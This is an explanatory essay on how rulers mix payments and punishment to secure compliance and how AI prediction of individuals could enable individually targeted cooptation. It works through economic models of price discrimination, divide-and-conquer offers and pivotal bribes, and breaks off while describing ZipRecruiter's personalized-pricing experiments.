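# AI-tailored incentives and individually targeted cooptation

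## Why rulers both pay and punish

Cooptation means giving people benefits in exchange for their support or silence. Repression means using punishment, or the threat of it, to stop people from opposing a ruler. All governments do some of both, but dictators depend most on cooptation and repression because their citizens have no regular chance to vote them out.

Individually targeted cooptation means tailoring each person's offer to what the ruler knows or predicts about them. One critic might get a job and another a cancelled debt, while a neighbour who would have kept quiet anyway gets nothing. Rulers have long dealt this way with generals and newspaper owners. Artificial intelligence (AI) is relevant because software that learns from records of past behaviour can estimate how each of millions of people is likely to act.

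Force alone does not reliably keep a ruler in office. Gandhi and Przeworski (2007), in *Authoritarian Institutions and the Survival of Autocrats*, contrast Stalin's 31 years in power with the three years of Pol Pot, who lost power after killing more than two million Cambodians. Force also costs money and works poorly in some places. Latin American military governments, for example, could crush armed groups more easily than they could control the universities or even their own civil servants. Most rulers also need people to do things like lend money or grow food, and people do these things better when they are rewarded.

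Political scientists call the broad version of this trade the authoritarian bargain, in which citizens give up political influence and the state spends money on them. *The Logic of Authoritarian Bargains* (Desai, Olofsgård and Yousef) tested the idea on 80 non-democratic states between 1975 and 1999. Welfare spending and political rights moved largely as expected, though the pattern did not hold in military and highly repressive dictatorships. Egorov and Sonin (2026) point out in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* that paying and punishing also compete for the same budget, since money shared with loyalists cannot be spent on police.

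The mix of payment and punishment has shifted over time. Guriev and Treisman (2015), in *How Modern Dictators Survive*, count mass killings under way in 22 per cent of non-democracies in 1980 and in 6 per cent in 2012. In their model, a ruler bribes or censors the well-informed few, and uses force against the general public only after bribes, censorship and propaganda have all failed. Large-scale violence therefore signals to everyone else that the ruler is in trouble.

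*Political Control* (Hassan, Mattingly and Nugent, 2022) distinguishes repression of whole regions or identity groups, whatever any one member did, from repression of specific people. Rulers can likewise pay whole groups or specific people.

| | Broad | Individually targeted |
|---|---|---|
| **Payment** | Oil-rich Middle Eastern states fund generous welfare from export earnings, which Desai and colleagues link to weaker pressure for political reform. | Vladimiro Montesinos, security chief to Peru's president Alberto Fujimori, paid television stations million-dollar bribes to skew their coverage, as Guriev and Treisman recount. |
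| **Punishment** | Nearly 3 million people starved in Soviet Ukraine's famine of the 1930s. Hassan and colleagues cite research that the worst-hit areas later gave the least support to Moscow's opponents. (Historians dispute how far Moscow intended the famine as punishment.) | Under President Ben Ali, the Tunisian state arrested the brothers of activists in hiding to make the activists show themselves, an example from Hassan and colleagues. |

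The individual payments in the table went to people who ran television stations. They were few, Montesinos knew who they were, and each could do him real damage. Ordinary citizens in the table receive only payments that are the same for everyone, partly because a ruler can find out only a limited amount about each of them.

### What frightened people hide

A ruler does not know what individual citizens think, because citizens have reason to hide it. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) calls this preference falsification, which means stating in public a political view one does not hold in private. In his model, each person weighs the reward or punishment for publicly taking a side, which becomes more favourable as more people join that side, against the discomfort of professing something they do not believe. A person who dislikes the government will therefore praise it while the opposition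 is small, and change sides once the opposition grows to that person's tipping point.

A small example shows why this is dangerous for a ruler. Suppose ten people privately detest the government. Two of them will protest once they see one protester, a third once he sees two, a fourth once she sees three, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. Nobody protests, so all ten look loyal to the ruler. Then one of the first two loses his temper and goes out alone. The other joins him, then the third, and soon all ten are in the street, though their opinions have hardly changed.

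Kuran's evidence comes from revolutions that rulers and others failed to foresee. In September 1977, 16 months before the Iranian monarchy ended, the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the movement against the Shah, told his own associates that the Shah would survive it. Two days before the Russian monarchy fell in 1917, the Tsarina dismissed the general strike in the capital as "a hooligan movement". Louis XVI counted the French middle class as his strongest support. Because all these revolutions succeeded, they don't show how often hidden discontent stays hidden. They do show that rulers with access to spies and police reports could still be caught by surprise.

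In the chapter *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe argues that power cannot give a ruler knowledge of other people's minds. The more people fear the ruler, the more carefully they watch their words, and the less the ruler learns about them. Wintrobe's example is the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent him every prize they had for it, and Nero concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. Wintrobe says that promises of vast sums do not reveal people's minds either. Someone who expects a reward for devotion has as good a reason to fake it as someone who expects a beating for lacking it.

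*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) models the idea as a game between a ruler and an opposition. Neither knows whether the ruler is popular, and both watch the same public display. A popular ruler always draws cheers, while an unpopular one is more likely to draw them the more repressive the regime is.

Suppose the ruler and the opposition both start with a 30 per cent estimate that the ruler is popular, and that a popular ruler always draws cheers. In a mild regime, where an unpopular ruler would draw cheers only one time in ten, cheering raises the estimate to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 81 per cent, and a cautious opposition stays at home. In a frightening regime, where an unpopular ruler would draw cheers eight times in ten, the same cheering raises it only to 35 per cent, and the opposition may well act. The ruler must then either call out the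 security forces, perhaps unnecessarily, or trust the applause, which could be fatal.

Gehlbach and colleagues find that the dilemma disappears in mild regimes, where applause is informative. It also disappears in the most repressive regimes, where the security forces are already on the payroll and calling them out costs so little that the ruler always does it. Rulers between these extremes gamble that the applause is sincere, and sometimes lose. The paper's example is the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, who addressed what he took for a friendly crowd in Bucharest in December 1989, heard jeers, and was dead within four days. In the paper's model, the ruler and the opposition always learn the same things. A ruler who could estimate hidden discontent while the opposition could not would know when calling out the police was worth the money.

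### How the number of supporters changes the price

A ruler who knows whose support matters must still decide how to buy it. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues built selectorate theory on this choice. The selectorate is everyone with some say in who rules. The winning coalition is the part of it whose support keeps the ruler in power, perhaps a few dozen officers under a junta and millions of voters in a large democracy. A ruler can buy that support with private goods, such as cash or import licences, which only the recipients enjoy, or with public goods, such as safe streets, which everyone enjoys.

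A ruler with a budget of 100 million dollars can give 100,000 dollars each to a coalition of 1,000 people, but only 100 dollars each to a coalition of a million. Suppose the same money would build a water system worth 150 dollars to each person who uses it. The ruler with 1,000 backers hands out cash, and the ruler with a million builds the water system. The switch comes at about 670,000 backers, because the water system costs the same however many people use it, while each backer's share of the cash falls below 150 dollars.

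The size of the selectorate, the pool from which a ruler can draw backers, also matters. A ruler who needs few backers and has a large pool can pay less for loyalty, because backers who know they are easy to replace stay loyal partly for fear of losing their privileges. Desai and colleagues make a similar point about the number of ordinary citizens. As the population grows, an extra dollar of transfers does less for each person, so the ruler has more reason to offer policy concessions instead.

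Many dictatorships have parties and parliaments. Gandhi and Przeworski argue that these are instruments of cooptation, though they can look like decoration. A ruler can hand over spoils directly, even from his own pocket, but the two sides have to bargain over policy concessions and write them down, so they need a forum whose membership the ruler controls. King Hussein of Jordan gave the Muslim Brotherhood, a moderate Islamic movement, influence over education and social policy in return for cooperation. Legislatures also help with the information problem, because a group can reveal what it wants there without appearing to resist. And the ruler can deal with a few leaders who answer for many followers, which is far easier than dealing with the followers themselves.

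Cooptation carries risks. Brazil's military rulers set up one party to support them and another to act as the opposition, but in 1967 and 1968 the parties rejected a government tax bill and refused to let the army prosecute a member of parliament who had insulted it. Such defeats are unusual, since autocrats get more than 96 per cent of their bills passed.

Gandhi and Przeworski tested the argument on 139 countries between 1946 and 1996. Rulers who could live off mineral exports, and so needed less cooperation, allowed fewer parties. Civilian dictators, who had no royal court or army to govern through, ruled alongside a legislature 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for monarchs and generals. Rulers whose institutions matched the strength of the threat they faced lasted longer. *Authoritarian institutions and regime survival*, a later study of 108 countries, also finds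 that legislatures stabilise dictators' rule, but that parties can destabilise it, because members of the elite fear democracy less if they expect their party to protect them under it.

### Why threats are cheap and promises are hard to keep

Seats in parliament suit organised groups. A ruler usually wants the mass of unorganised people only to refrain from doing something, and punishment has an advantage here. The sociologist Pamela Oliver identified it in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action* (1980), which is about strikes, charities and protest movements, where members reward and punish one another. Oliver argues that a reward for complying and an equal punishment for refusing give a person the same incentive, since each widens the gap between the two choices by the same amount. They are very different for whoever supplies them, because rewards go to those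 who comply and punishments to those who refuse.

Suppose a group has *n* members, *k* of whom comply, and each reward or punishment costs the ruler *M*. Rewarding everyone who complies costs *M* × *k*, and punishing everyone who doesn't costs *M* × (*n* − *k*). If the group has 1,000 people, *M* is 100 dollars and 100 people comply, rewards cost 10,000 dollars and punishments cost 90,000. If 900 comply, rewards cost 90,000 dollars and punishments cost 10,000. The two cost the same when exactly half the group complies. At full compliance, rewards cost 100,000 dollars, while punishments cost only what it takes to make the threat believable.

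In politics, this explains much of why rulers reward the few and threaten the many. A ruler who needs devoted work from 200 officials should pay them, but a threat is a much cheaper way to keep ten million people off the streets, as long as nearly all of them comply. Paying the ten million would also be wasteful, because most of them would have stayed home for less money or none, and a ruler who cannot tell which ones would pay them all in full.

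Oliver describes problems with punishment that are easy to miss. Somebody has to detect the people who refuse. When nearly everyone complies, enforcement seems wasteful and lapses, so more people refuse and enforcement has to resume. People who are punished often turn hostile and refuse again as soon as they think they can get away with it. Most importantly, rulers can sustain a threat only while few people defy it. If most people refuse at once, rulers can't punish them all, and Kuran's model describes how a country can go from almost no refusals to a great many within weeks.

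Oliver also notes that a reward can become a threat, because people who are used to a benefit that nearly everyone receives feel its withdrawal as a punishment. A ruler who gives widely and takes away selectively therefore gets some of the cost advantage of punishment without violence.

With payments, and to a lesser extent with threats, neither side can be sure the other will keep the bargain once it has what it wanted. Economists call this a commitment problem. Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, models it as a game between a dictator and a potential rival. Once the rival gives up plotting in return for a favour, he is harmless, so the dictator does better by withholding the favour. The rival can foresee this, which gives him a reason to keep plotting.

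If the rival does build an organisation, the problem is that he may rebel even after being paid. Suppose holding office is worth 100. The rival's organisation already gives him control worth 20 without a fight, while a rebellion costs 10 and succeeds half the time. Rebelling is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40, which is more than 20, so he rebels. A bribe does not help, because he keeps it whether or not he rebels, which raises both payoffs equally. Magaloni concludes that the immediate payments selectorate theory relies on cannot buy off a rival strong enough to win.

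Magaloni's partial remedy is a ruling party that controls appointments and looks likely to outlast any one leader. Members who stay loyal can expect better posts later, which gives them a lasting reason for loyalty that a single payment cannot. In data covering 1950 to 2000, Magaloni finds that party dictatorships last longer than military ones. But Boix and Svolik (2009) show that such arrangements bind a dictator only while his allies could credibly rebel, and that he abandons the arrangements once power shifts far enough towards him.

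An ordinary citizen cannot overthrow a ruler alone, so the ruler loses little if one takes the money and then rebels. The citizen is much more at risk, because the ruler may stop paying. Small regular payments, each conditional on the recipient's conduct over the previous month, would reassure both sides somewhat, but only if someone keeps track of that conduct.

Paying ordinary people individually has therefore had serious drawbacks for rulers. Payments cost more with each person who accepts, while threats cost less with each person who complies. Rulers also could not see whom to pay, how little would be enough, or whether the recipient had kept the bargain. The expense comes largely from this lack of knowledge, since a ruler who knew more would pay fewer people and pay most of them less. However, better knowledge of individuals also makes punishment easier to target, and Xu Xu, a political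 scientist who has studied surveillance in Chinese counties, gives reasons to think that rulers will use it for that. It is therefore unclear whether easier prediction would lead rulers to pay people one by one or only make them better at finding the ones to punish.

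## What a ruler gains by offering each person a different payment

Economists first studied individual offers by looking at sellers. A shop that sells a coat at one price loses the customers who would have paid slightly less, and gives a bargain to those who would have paid far more. It can recover some of this lost revenue through price discrimination, which means charging or paying different people different amounts for the same thing. Arthur Pigou divided the practice into three degrees in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), and economists still use his labels.

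Under first-degree price discrimination, the seller charges each buyer the most that buyer would pay. Under Pigou's second degree, the seller uses only a few price steps, so everyone who would pay 100 dollars or more pays 100, everyone who would pay between 80 and 100 pays 80, and so on. Later economists instead used "second degree" for price lists that are the same for everyone, such as quantity discounts, where buyers sort themselves. Under third-degree price discrimination, the seller sees only which group a buyer belongs to and sets prices by group, for example by charging students less than other adults. Pigou expected only group prices to matter in practice.

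A ruler who wants people to stay quiet is buying their compliance. Each citizen has an acceptance price, the smallest payment for which that person will comply, and the ruler wants to pay as little above it as possible. The theory of price discrimination still applies when the party setting prices is a buyer. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal 1999) models one party making offers to many others, and its results are the same whether that party is buying or selling. A bigger subsidy for a restless province is a group price, while individually targeted cooptation attempts what Pigou called first-degree price discrimination, which here means paying each person exactly their acceptance price.

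### What it saves to know each person's price

Suppose a country has 1,000,000 citizens, and the minimum payment each would accept to stay quiet ranges evenly from 0 to 100 dollars. The ruler feels safe if 800,000 of them stay quiet. The ruler knows how these prices vary across the country but not who has which price, so everyone gets the same offer. An offer of 80 dollars wins over the 800,000 people whose price is 80 dollars or less, at a total cost of 64 million dollars.

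A ruler who knew each person's acceptance price would pay each of those 800,000 people exactly that amount. Their prices average 40 dollars, so the total would be 32 million dollars. Paying everyone 80 dollars costs 64 million, and the other 32 million is surplus payment, the part of a payment above a person's acceptance price. A woman who would have stayed quiet for 10 dollars gets 70 dollars of surplus. Economists call this information rent, because she gets it by knowing her acceptance price when the ruler doesn't.

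Rough sorting captures most of the saving. Suppose the ruler can tell only which half of the 800,000 people is cheaper. Paying 40 dollars each to the 400,000 with prices up to 40 dollars, and 80 dollars each to the rest, costs 48 million dollars.

| What the ruler knows about each person | Total payments | Share of the possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64 million | None |
| Which of 2 price bands | 48 million | Half |
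| Which of 4 price bands | 40 million | Three quarters |
| Which of 10 price bands | 35.2 million | Nine tenths |
| The exact price | 32 million | All |

With *b* equal bands the cost is 32 × (1 + 1/*b*) million dollars, because the ruler overpays each person by half the width of a band on average. Going from one band to two saves 16 million, while going from ten bands to perfect knowledge saves only another 3.2 million. If a forecast was never wrong by more than 10 dollars, the ruler could add 10 dollars to every estimate to avoid underpaying anyone and spend about 40 million, roughly the same as with four bands.

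Real prices are probably more lopsided than the evenly spaced ones above, since many people would stay at home for little or nothing. Suppose 790,000 of the 800,000 would accept 1 dollar and the other 10,000 hold out for 80. Paying everyone the same amount would still cost 64 million dollars, because the payment would have to be 80 dollars for the 10,000 to accept it. A ruler who knew which people were expensive would spend about 1.6 million. If everyone's price lay between 75 and 80 dollars, the ruler would save hardly anything by learning who was who. Prediction is worth most to a ruler when few people are expensive and he cannot otherwise tell who they are.

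### Adding a threat

Now suppose the police catch one in five of the people who refuse to stay quiet, and each person they catch loses 100 dollars. The expected loss from refusing is 20 dollars, so everyone will accept 20 dollars less than before. The person who wanted 80 dollars now accepts 60, and the single payment costs 48 million dollars.

Exact individual payments reduce the cost to 18 million dollars. The 200,000 people whose price was below 20 dollars stay quiet without payment, and the 600,000 with prices between 20 and 80 dollars get an average of 30 dollars each. The ruler must also bear the cost of punishing the 40,000 people the police catch among the 200,000 who still refuse.

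| Chance of catching a refuser | Same payment for everyone | Exact individual payments | Number of punishments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 million | 32 million | 0 |
| 20 per cent | 48 million | 18 million | 40,000 |
| 50 per cent | 24 million | 4.5 million | 100,000 |

Better information lets a ruler pay citizens less, whether the ruler uses it to tailor payments or to punish people who refuse them. Knowing the least each person would accept cuts the bill from 64 million to 32 million. Catching and punishing half the refusers instead cuts it to 24 million. A ruler who does both buys the silence of 800,000 people for 7 per cent of the original cost.

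The two uses of information affect citizens differently, however. In every case, the 800,000 people make a sacrifice worth 32 million dollars by staying quiet. When the ruler pays everyone the same and makes no threat, they end up 32 million ahead. With exact payments and no threat they break even, and they cannot do worse because each is free to refuse. With exact payments and a 50 per cent chance of punishment they receive 4.5 million, which leaves them 27.5 million worse off than if the ruler had left them alone.

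The threat is worthwhile only if punishments, including the police work, cost less than the threat saves. For a ruler who pays everyone the same, a 20 per cent chance of catching refusers saves 16 million dollars and requires 40,000 punishments, so each punishment must cost less than 400 dollars. For a ruler who knows each person's exact price, the threat saves only 14 million, and the break-even cost is 350 dollars. Raising the chance from 20 to 50 per cent is worth up to 400 dollars per extra punishment to the first ruler but only 225 to the second. In this example, a ruler who can tailor payments to individuals gains less from additional policing. That is a reason to expect some shift towards payment, unless the data used to tailor payments also make refusers much cheaper to catch.

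Oliver's asymmetry between rewards and punishments applies here, since the ruler pays the 800,000 people who comply and punishes only some of the 200,000 who refuse. If the police could catch 80 per cent of refusers, the ruler would not need to pay anyone.

Criminal groups face a similar choice between money and force. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), in *Plata o Plomo?* ("silver or lead?"), modelled groups that use both bribes and threats to influence officials. In the model, threats make public office less rewarding, so fewer able people seek it. Pulejo and Querubín (2023), in *Plata y Plomo*, found that Italian politicians with higher salaries blocked more corruption in public contracts and suffered more criminal attacks. The attackers seem to have turned to violence against politicians who had become expensive to bribe. Governments differ from criminal groups, but they too can turn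 to force when buying compliance becomes expensive.

The worked example assumes that sorting people is free and accurate, and that the ruler can see who stayed quiet, pays only them and keeps his promises. It also assumes that people accept any offer that covers their price, even if a neighbour gets ten times as much for the same thing. Finally, it assumes that each person decides without regard to what others do, and that nobody exaggerates their price. People are often cheaper to buy when they take others' choices into account, but exaggeration makes them more expensive.

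### Why a group can cost less than its members

Protesting is usually safer and more worthwhile when others join. Suppose three identical people are deciding whether to protest. Someone who protests alone loses 20 dollars' worth of well-being, perhaps through fear or a beating. If two protest, each gains 10 dollars' worth, and if all three do, each gains 40. Anyone who stays home gains and loses nothing.

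Without any payment, two outcomes are stable. If all three people expect the others to stay at home, nobody goes, because going alone is unpleasant. If all three expect the others to go, everyone does. To be sure of preventing the protest, a ruler might pay each of them 40 dollars to stay at home, or 120 dollars in total. An equal payment of only 30 dollars would leave the protest possible, because people who expected the others to go would still prefer protesting, which is worth 40 dollars to each of them when all three go.

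Unequal payments do the job for 50 dollars:

1. The first person gets 40 dollars for staying at home. Protesting could never bring more than 40, so this person stays at home whatever the others do. (An extra cent settles the tie.)
2. The second person knows the first will not come, so at most two people can protest and the most anyone can gain is 10 dollars. An offer of 10 is enough.
3. The third person could now only protest alone, and stays at home for nothing.

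Adding an expected penalty of 20 dollars for protesting lowers the three people's gains from protesting to −40, −10 and 20 dollars. The ruler then needs to pay 20 dollars to only the person who would still gain, because the other two stay at home without payment. Paying all three equally would cost 60 dollars.

Economists call this divide and conquer. In Segal's model, the paying side profits by making refusal less attractive, and each person who accepts can make refusal less attractive to those who haven't yet accepted. In one of Segal's cases, an established manufacturer pays customers to sign contracts promising never to buy from a rival. Each signature makes a cheaper rival less likely to find the market worth entering, so the remaining customers lose less by signing.

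Chan's *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* works out the best scheme for a wide class of such problems. The payer ranks people by a measure of how they affect one another, then makes offers that lead them to accept in that order. The ranking can produce large gaps between similar people. In the example, three identical people get 40, 10 and nothing. In a related result for rewards in general, Eyal Winter's *Incentives and Discrimination* (2003) shows that negligible differences between people can lead to major differences in what the best scheme pays them.

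A ruler who knew how people influence one another could also break the kind of chain that Kuran described. In the earlier example of ten secret opponents, paying only the third person to stay at home would stop the protest at two people, because the fourth joins only after seeing three. A ruler without that knowledge would have to pay most of the ten or risk the protest spreading.

Divide and conquer requires the second person to know what the first has accepted. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, found that such offers can work when everyone can see them, but not when they are private and a person who gets a surprising offer assumes that everyone else's is unchanged. In the example, a ruler making secret offers is tempted to save the first 40 dollars, and the second person, who suspects this, may still expect the first to protest. A ruler who sends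 each citizen a confidential offer by phone therefore loses much of the advantage of divide and conquer. Publishing the offers would restore it, but would also expose the people who took the money.

Segal considers a harsher scheme in which the payer's dealings with each person depend on everyone's answers. The payer then does best by offering terms that maximise the total gain and threatening anyone who refuses with the harshest punishment available. This works only if each person's answer makes a difference. In a large group where any answer might not arrive (Segal's example is a letter lost in the mail), one answer matters little and the scheme fails. Such schemes therefore suit small groups, such as a cabinet or a village, better than a nation.

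### Promises that almost never fall due

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows that committees can be cheaper still to bribe. In one example, three neighbours jointly own a green area that a developer wants to buy at a very low price and fill with houses. The sale needs two of the three votes, and each neighbour would lose 10,000 dollars' worth of enjoyment if it went through. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus 10,000 dollars if that vote turns out to be decisive.

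Each neighbour now does better by voting yes, whatever the others do. If the other two vote the same way, a yes vote earns the neighbour a penny without changing the outcome. If they split, a yes vote decides the matter, and the 10,000 dollars make up for the loss. So all three vote yes. Since no single vote was decisive, the developer owes three pennies for a decision that costs the neighbours 30,000 dollars.

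The method works on committees of any size and under any majority rule except unanimity, because unanimity makes every vote decisive. Dal Bó offers it as one explanation for why political favours seem so cheap, citing American data in which some interest groups receive benefits worth around 10,000 times what they spend. The figure fits the theory but could have other causes.

Several things raise the price:

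- **Simpler offers.** A developer who can reward only a yes vote, or only a favourable result, must fully compensate two of the three neighbours, at a cost of 20,000 dollars.
- **A personal cost of voting yes.** If voting yes costs each neighbour 1,000 dollars in shame or lost reputation, whatever the result, the developer must pay all three of them for it, or 3,000 dollars in total.
- **Agreements among the voters.** Neighbours who sign a contract that fines anyone who votes yes can push the price as high as they like. Dal Bó suggests that political parties do something similar for legislators.
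- **A chance to change the rules.** If the neighbours can first vote in secret on switching to unanimity, the nearly free bribe stops working.

Secret ballots also help, because they hide each person's vote from the developer. Dal Bó notes that a buyer who knows only the vote totals could still, in theory, rig a general election with complicated offers. But the buyer would probably have to advertise them in the mass media.

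Voting is a special case, but protesters can also care about the result, their own part in it, or both. Part of a person's price for staying at home may be the value they place on the change the protest could bring. One person's absence from a crowd of 100,000 almost never decides whether that change happens, so a ruler could promise full compensation to anyone whose absence proved decisive and expect to pay nobody. The rest of the price covers what the person would suffer by staying at home, such as the shame of letting friends down, and the ruler has to pay this in full. For ordinary citizens, therefore, the part the ruler actually has to pay is mostly personal, which makes it harder to guess from someone's political opinions alone.

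Pivotal bribes, as Dal Bó calls these promises, also depend on voters believing that the briber would pay if a vote were decisive. Dal Bó assumes that they do, and suggests that a long-established corporation might earn a reputation for keeping its word. Voters might not believe a dictator who has abandoned past bargains.

### Can more information leave people better off?

In the worked example, each improvement in the ruler's knowledge left citizens with less money. In ordinary markets, information about buyers does not always have this effect. *The Limits of Price Discrimination with a Bayesian Seller* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Suppose 100 people want a product that costs nothing to make, and 49 would pay up to 1 dollar while 51 would pay up to 2. A seller who must choose one price charges 2 dollars, which earns 102 dollars instead of 100, and the buyers gain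 nothing.

Now the seller gets a list that splits the customers into two groups. One contains all 49 customers who would pay 1 dollar and 48 of those who would pay 2, and the other contains the remaining three. In the large group, charging 1 dollar brings in 97 dollars and charging 2 brings in 96, so the seller charges 1. With the 6 dollars from the small group, the seller earns 103 in total, and 48 buyers each save a dollar. Both sides are better off because 49 people who used to go without now buy the product.

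*The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2013) describes the possible outcomes when a seller charges different groups of customers different prices. Buyers as a group cannot end up worse off than if they bought nothing, the seller cannot earn less than with a single price, and the two sides together cannot gain more than the product is worth to all the buyers. The paper's main result is that any outcome within those limits is possible under some way of dividing the customers into groups. *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (Kuwahara, 2026) corrects a supporting claim about merging groups that face the same price, but the main result stands.

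In their example, equal numbers of people value a product at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 dollars. The seller's best single price is 3 dollars, which earns the seller an average of 1.80 per person and leaves buyers an average gain of 0.60. Another 0.60 is lost because the people who value the product at 1 or 2 dollars don't buy it. A seller who knew every person's value would take the full 3 dollars per person on average. If the seller could only sort people into groups and charge each group its own price, some groupings would leave the seller at 1.80, but the buyers' gain could be as high as 1.20 or as low as nothing, depending on the grouping. Who benefits therefore depends heavily on the form of the seller's information, and not only on how much the seller has.

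The same thing can happen when a ruler buys people's silence. Suppose each person's silence is worth 3 dollars to the ruler, and 51 people would accept 1 dollar while 49 want 2. If he must make everyone the same offer, he does best by paying 1 dollar and giving up on the 49. Now suppose he can identify 3 of the 51 but cannot tell the other 48 from the 49 who want 2 dollars. He would then offer that whole group of 97 people 2 dollars each. Information can thus lead a ruler to buy off people he would otherwise have ignored or punished, and some people who would have accepted less gain as well.

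That possibility is much weaker for a ruler than for a shop because of who draws up the groups. Bergemann and colleagues imagine an internet company that holds data on customers and releases it in a form that helps them, perhaps under pressure from regulators. A ruler who collects his own data has no such intermediary, so once he can pick out the 48 cheap people from the mixed group, he can pay them 1 dollar each. Having only one buyer does not explain the difference, since Bergemann and colleagues already assume a single seller and the example above works with a single buyer.

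In the earlier example of 1,000,000 citizens, no grouping could make the citizens better off overall, because the ruler needed a fixed number of them, 800,000. He never has to spend more than 64 million, since he can always offer everyone the same payment, and even the 800,000 citizens who would accept the least require at least 32 million in total. The citizens' total surplus therefore cannot exceed the 32 million they already get from a single payment.

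The threat of punishment weakens the result most. Buyers as a group can never lose in Bergemann and colleagues' model, because nobody has to buy. A citizen who refuses a ruler's offer, however, may go to prison. The ruler's information can still leave that citizen better off than a less tailored offer backed by the same threat, but the citizen can now lose as much as the expected penalty. If the information also helps the police catch refusers, the possible loss is even larger.

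Later work also narrows the hopeful result for ordinary markets. Deng and colleagues find that the best outcome for buyers may be out of reach when the seller's costs are uncertain and only the seller knows them. In the political case, a well-meaning intermediary would similarly have to know how much each person's silence was worth to the ruler. Farboodi, Haghpanah and Shourideh (2025), in *Good Data and Bad Data*, study sellers who can learn a customer's type but never the exact amount the customer would pay. They find that, when demand follows one of several common patterns, any additional data leave buyers worse off and reduce the combined gains of buyers and seller. In other cases, more data always help. Prediction is therefore unlikely to always help or always harm the people whose prices a company or government predicts, but the conditions that protect them are mostly missing when a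 ruler does the predicting.

### Why people hide a low price

Even an intermediary who wanted to help customers would have trouble getting honest answers. When buyers are grouped in a way that benefits them, people with the same valuation end up in different groups with different prices, so buyers would still have a reason to misreport what they would pay, as Bergemann and colleagues point out. Citizens who expect further offers from a ruler have an even stronger reason to misreport.

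Suppose a ruler makes monthly offers for a year to a population in which some people have a price of 20 dollars and others a price of 80. In January he offers everyone 20. If a woman whose price is 20 accepts, she reveals her price and gets 20 dollars a month for the rest of the year, which leaves her no surplus. If she refuses and the ruler concludes that her price is 80, she gets 80 a month from February onwards, a surplus of 60 dollars a month, or 660 dollars over the eleven months.

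To get her to accept in January, the ruler would have to pay her 680 dollars that month. But people whose price is 80 dollars would also take the 680 and then turn down the 20 dollars a month offered afterward, so the ruler would spend a lot without learning whose price was low.

This is the ratchet effect, in which people hold back because a good response today brings worse terms tomorrow. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) studies it in centrally planned economies, where a planner revises each factory's targets after seeing its output. Factories produce less than they could to avoid harder targets later. The planner in the model cannot credibly promise to leave the targets alone or to revise them in a particular way. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) studies a two-period version in which the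 payer revises the terms after seeing how the other side performed.

Gerardi and Maestri, in *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, study a firm and a worker who deal with each other indefinitely and are both very patient. If the firm thinks the worker is probably unproductive, it offers the same contract to both types and never learns which type the worker is. If it thinks the worker is probably productive, it gets rid of the unproductive type at the very start. Here, the equivalent of a productive worker is a citizen who would accept a small payment. Where such citizens are rare, a ruler would pay everyone the higher amount and learn nothing about individuals. Where they are common, he would make low offers and stop paying everyone else, who might then face the police.

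The ratchet effect also complicates small regular payments, which would otherwise ease the commitment problem. Each month gives the ruler another chance to cut the offer, so people have more reason to hold out at the beginning. A threat only partly offsets this, because an expected penalty of 20 dollars for refusing in January is small compared with a gain of 660 dollars.

In all these models, the payer learns about people only from how they respond to offers or perform under them, which is why holding back works. If a ruler estimated prices from debts, purchases or phone records instead, refusing an offer would do little to change the estimate. To hide a low price, a person would need to know which records counted and then alter them, for instance by borrowing from relatives instead of a bank. People who knew this could also mislead the ruler into paying them, as some protesters in China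 do by making trouble.

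## How companies learn what each customer or worker will accept

Companies already use customer data to set some individual prices, and critics accuse a few of setting wages in the same way. Because companies can run experiments and measure the revenue, their experience is the best evidence on how much a payer can learn about individuals and what that knowledge is worth.

### ZipRecruiter's two experiments

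ZipRecruiter is an American website where employers pay a monthly fee to advertise jobs and receive matching résumés. In 2015 it charged small employers, typically firms with fewer than 50 staff, 99 dollars a month. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2022) report two experiments they ran with the company to find out how much these employers would pay.

New employers on the site had to answer questions about the firm and the job before they saw a price, such as where the job was and whether it came with medical insurance. In September 2015, 7,867 employers reached the payment page, which showed each of them one of ten monthly prices between 19 and 399 dollars, picked at random. Because the prices were random, any consistent difference in sales came from the price. At 19 dollars, 36 per cent of employers subscribed, compared with 24 per cent at 99 dollars and 11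 per cent at 399 dollars.

Dubé and Misra then modelled how employers differed in their response to price. They turned the answers to 12 questions into 133 yes-or-no features. In the model, an employer offered price *p* subscribes with probability e^(*a* + *bp*) / (1 + e^(*a* + *bp*)), where *a* measures how much the employer wants the service and *b*, which is negative, measures how strongly a higher price deters it. Both *a* and *b* depend on the employer's answers. A statistical procedure dropped the features that did little to predict purchases. Dubé and Misra repeated the estimate 100 times, weighting the data differently each time, to see how uncertain it was.

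The model gives the chance that an employer with particular answers will buy at each price, not the most that a particular employer would pay. That is enough to choose a price. Serving one more customer cost ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so the best price is the one with the highest expected revenue, which is the price multiplied by the chance of a sale. Suppose one type of employer has a 30 per cent chance of subscribing at 150 dollars and a 10 per cent chance at 350. Expected revenue is 45 dollars at the lower price and 35 at the higher, so the lower price is better. For an employer with chances of 25 and 20 per cent, expected revenue is 37.50 and 70 dollars, so the higher price is better.

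The second experiment, in October and November 2015, tested the results on new employers. A quarter saw the old price, a quarter saw 249 dollars, and half saw a price computed from their own answers, up to a limit of 499 dollars that ZipRecruiter insisted on.

| Monthly price | Share who subscribed | Revenue per employer shown the price |
|---|---|---|
| 99 dollars for everyone | 23 per cent | 22.57 dollars |
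| 249 dollars for everyone | 15 per cent | 37.79 dollars |
| Personalised, up to 499 dollars | 15 per cent | 41.59 dollars |

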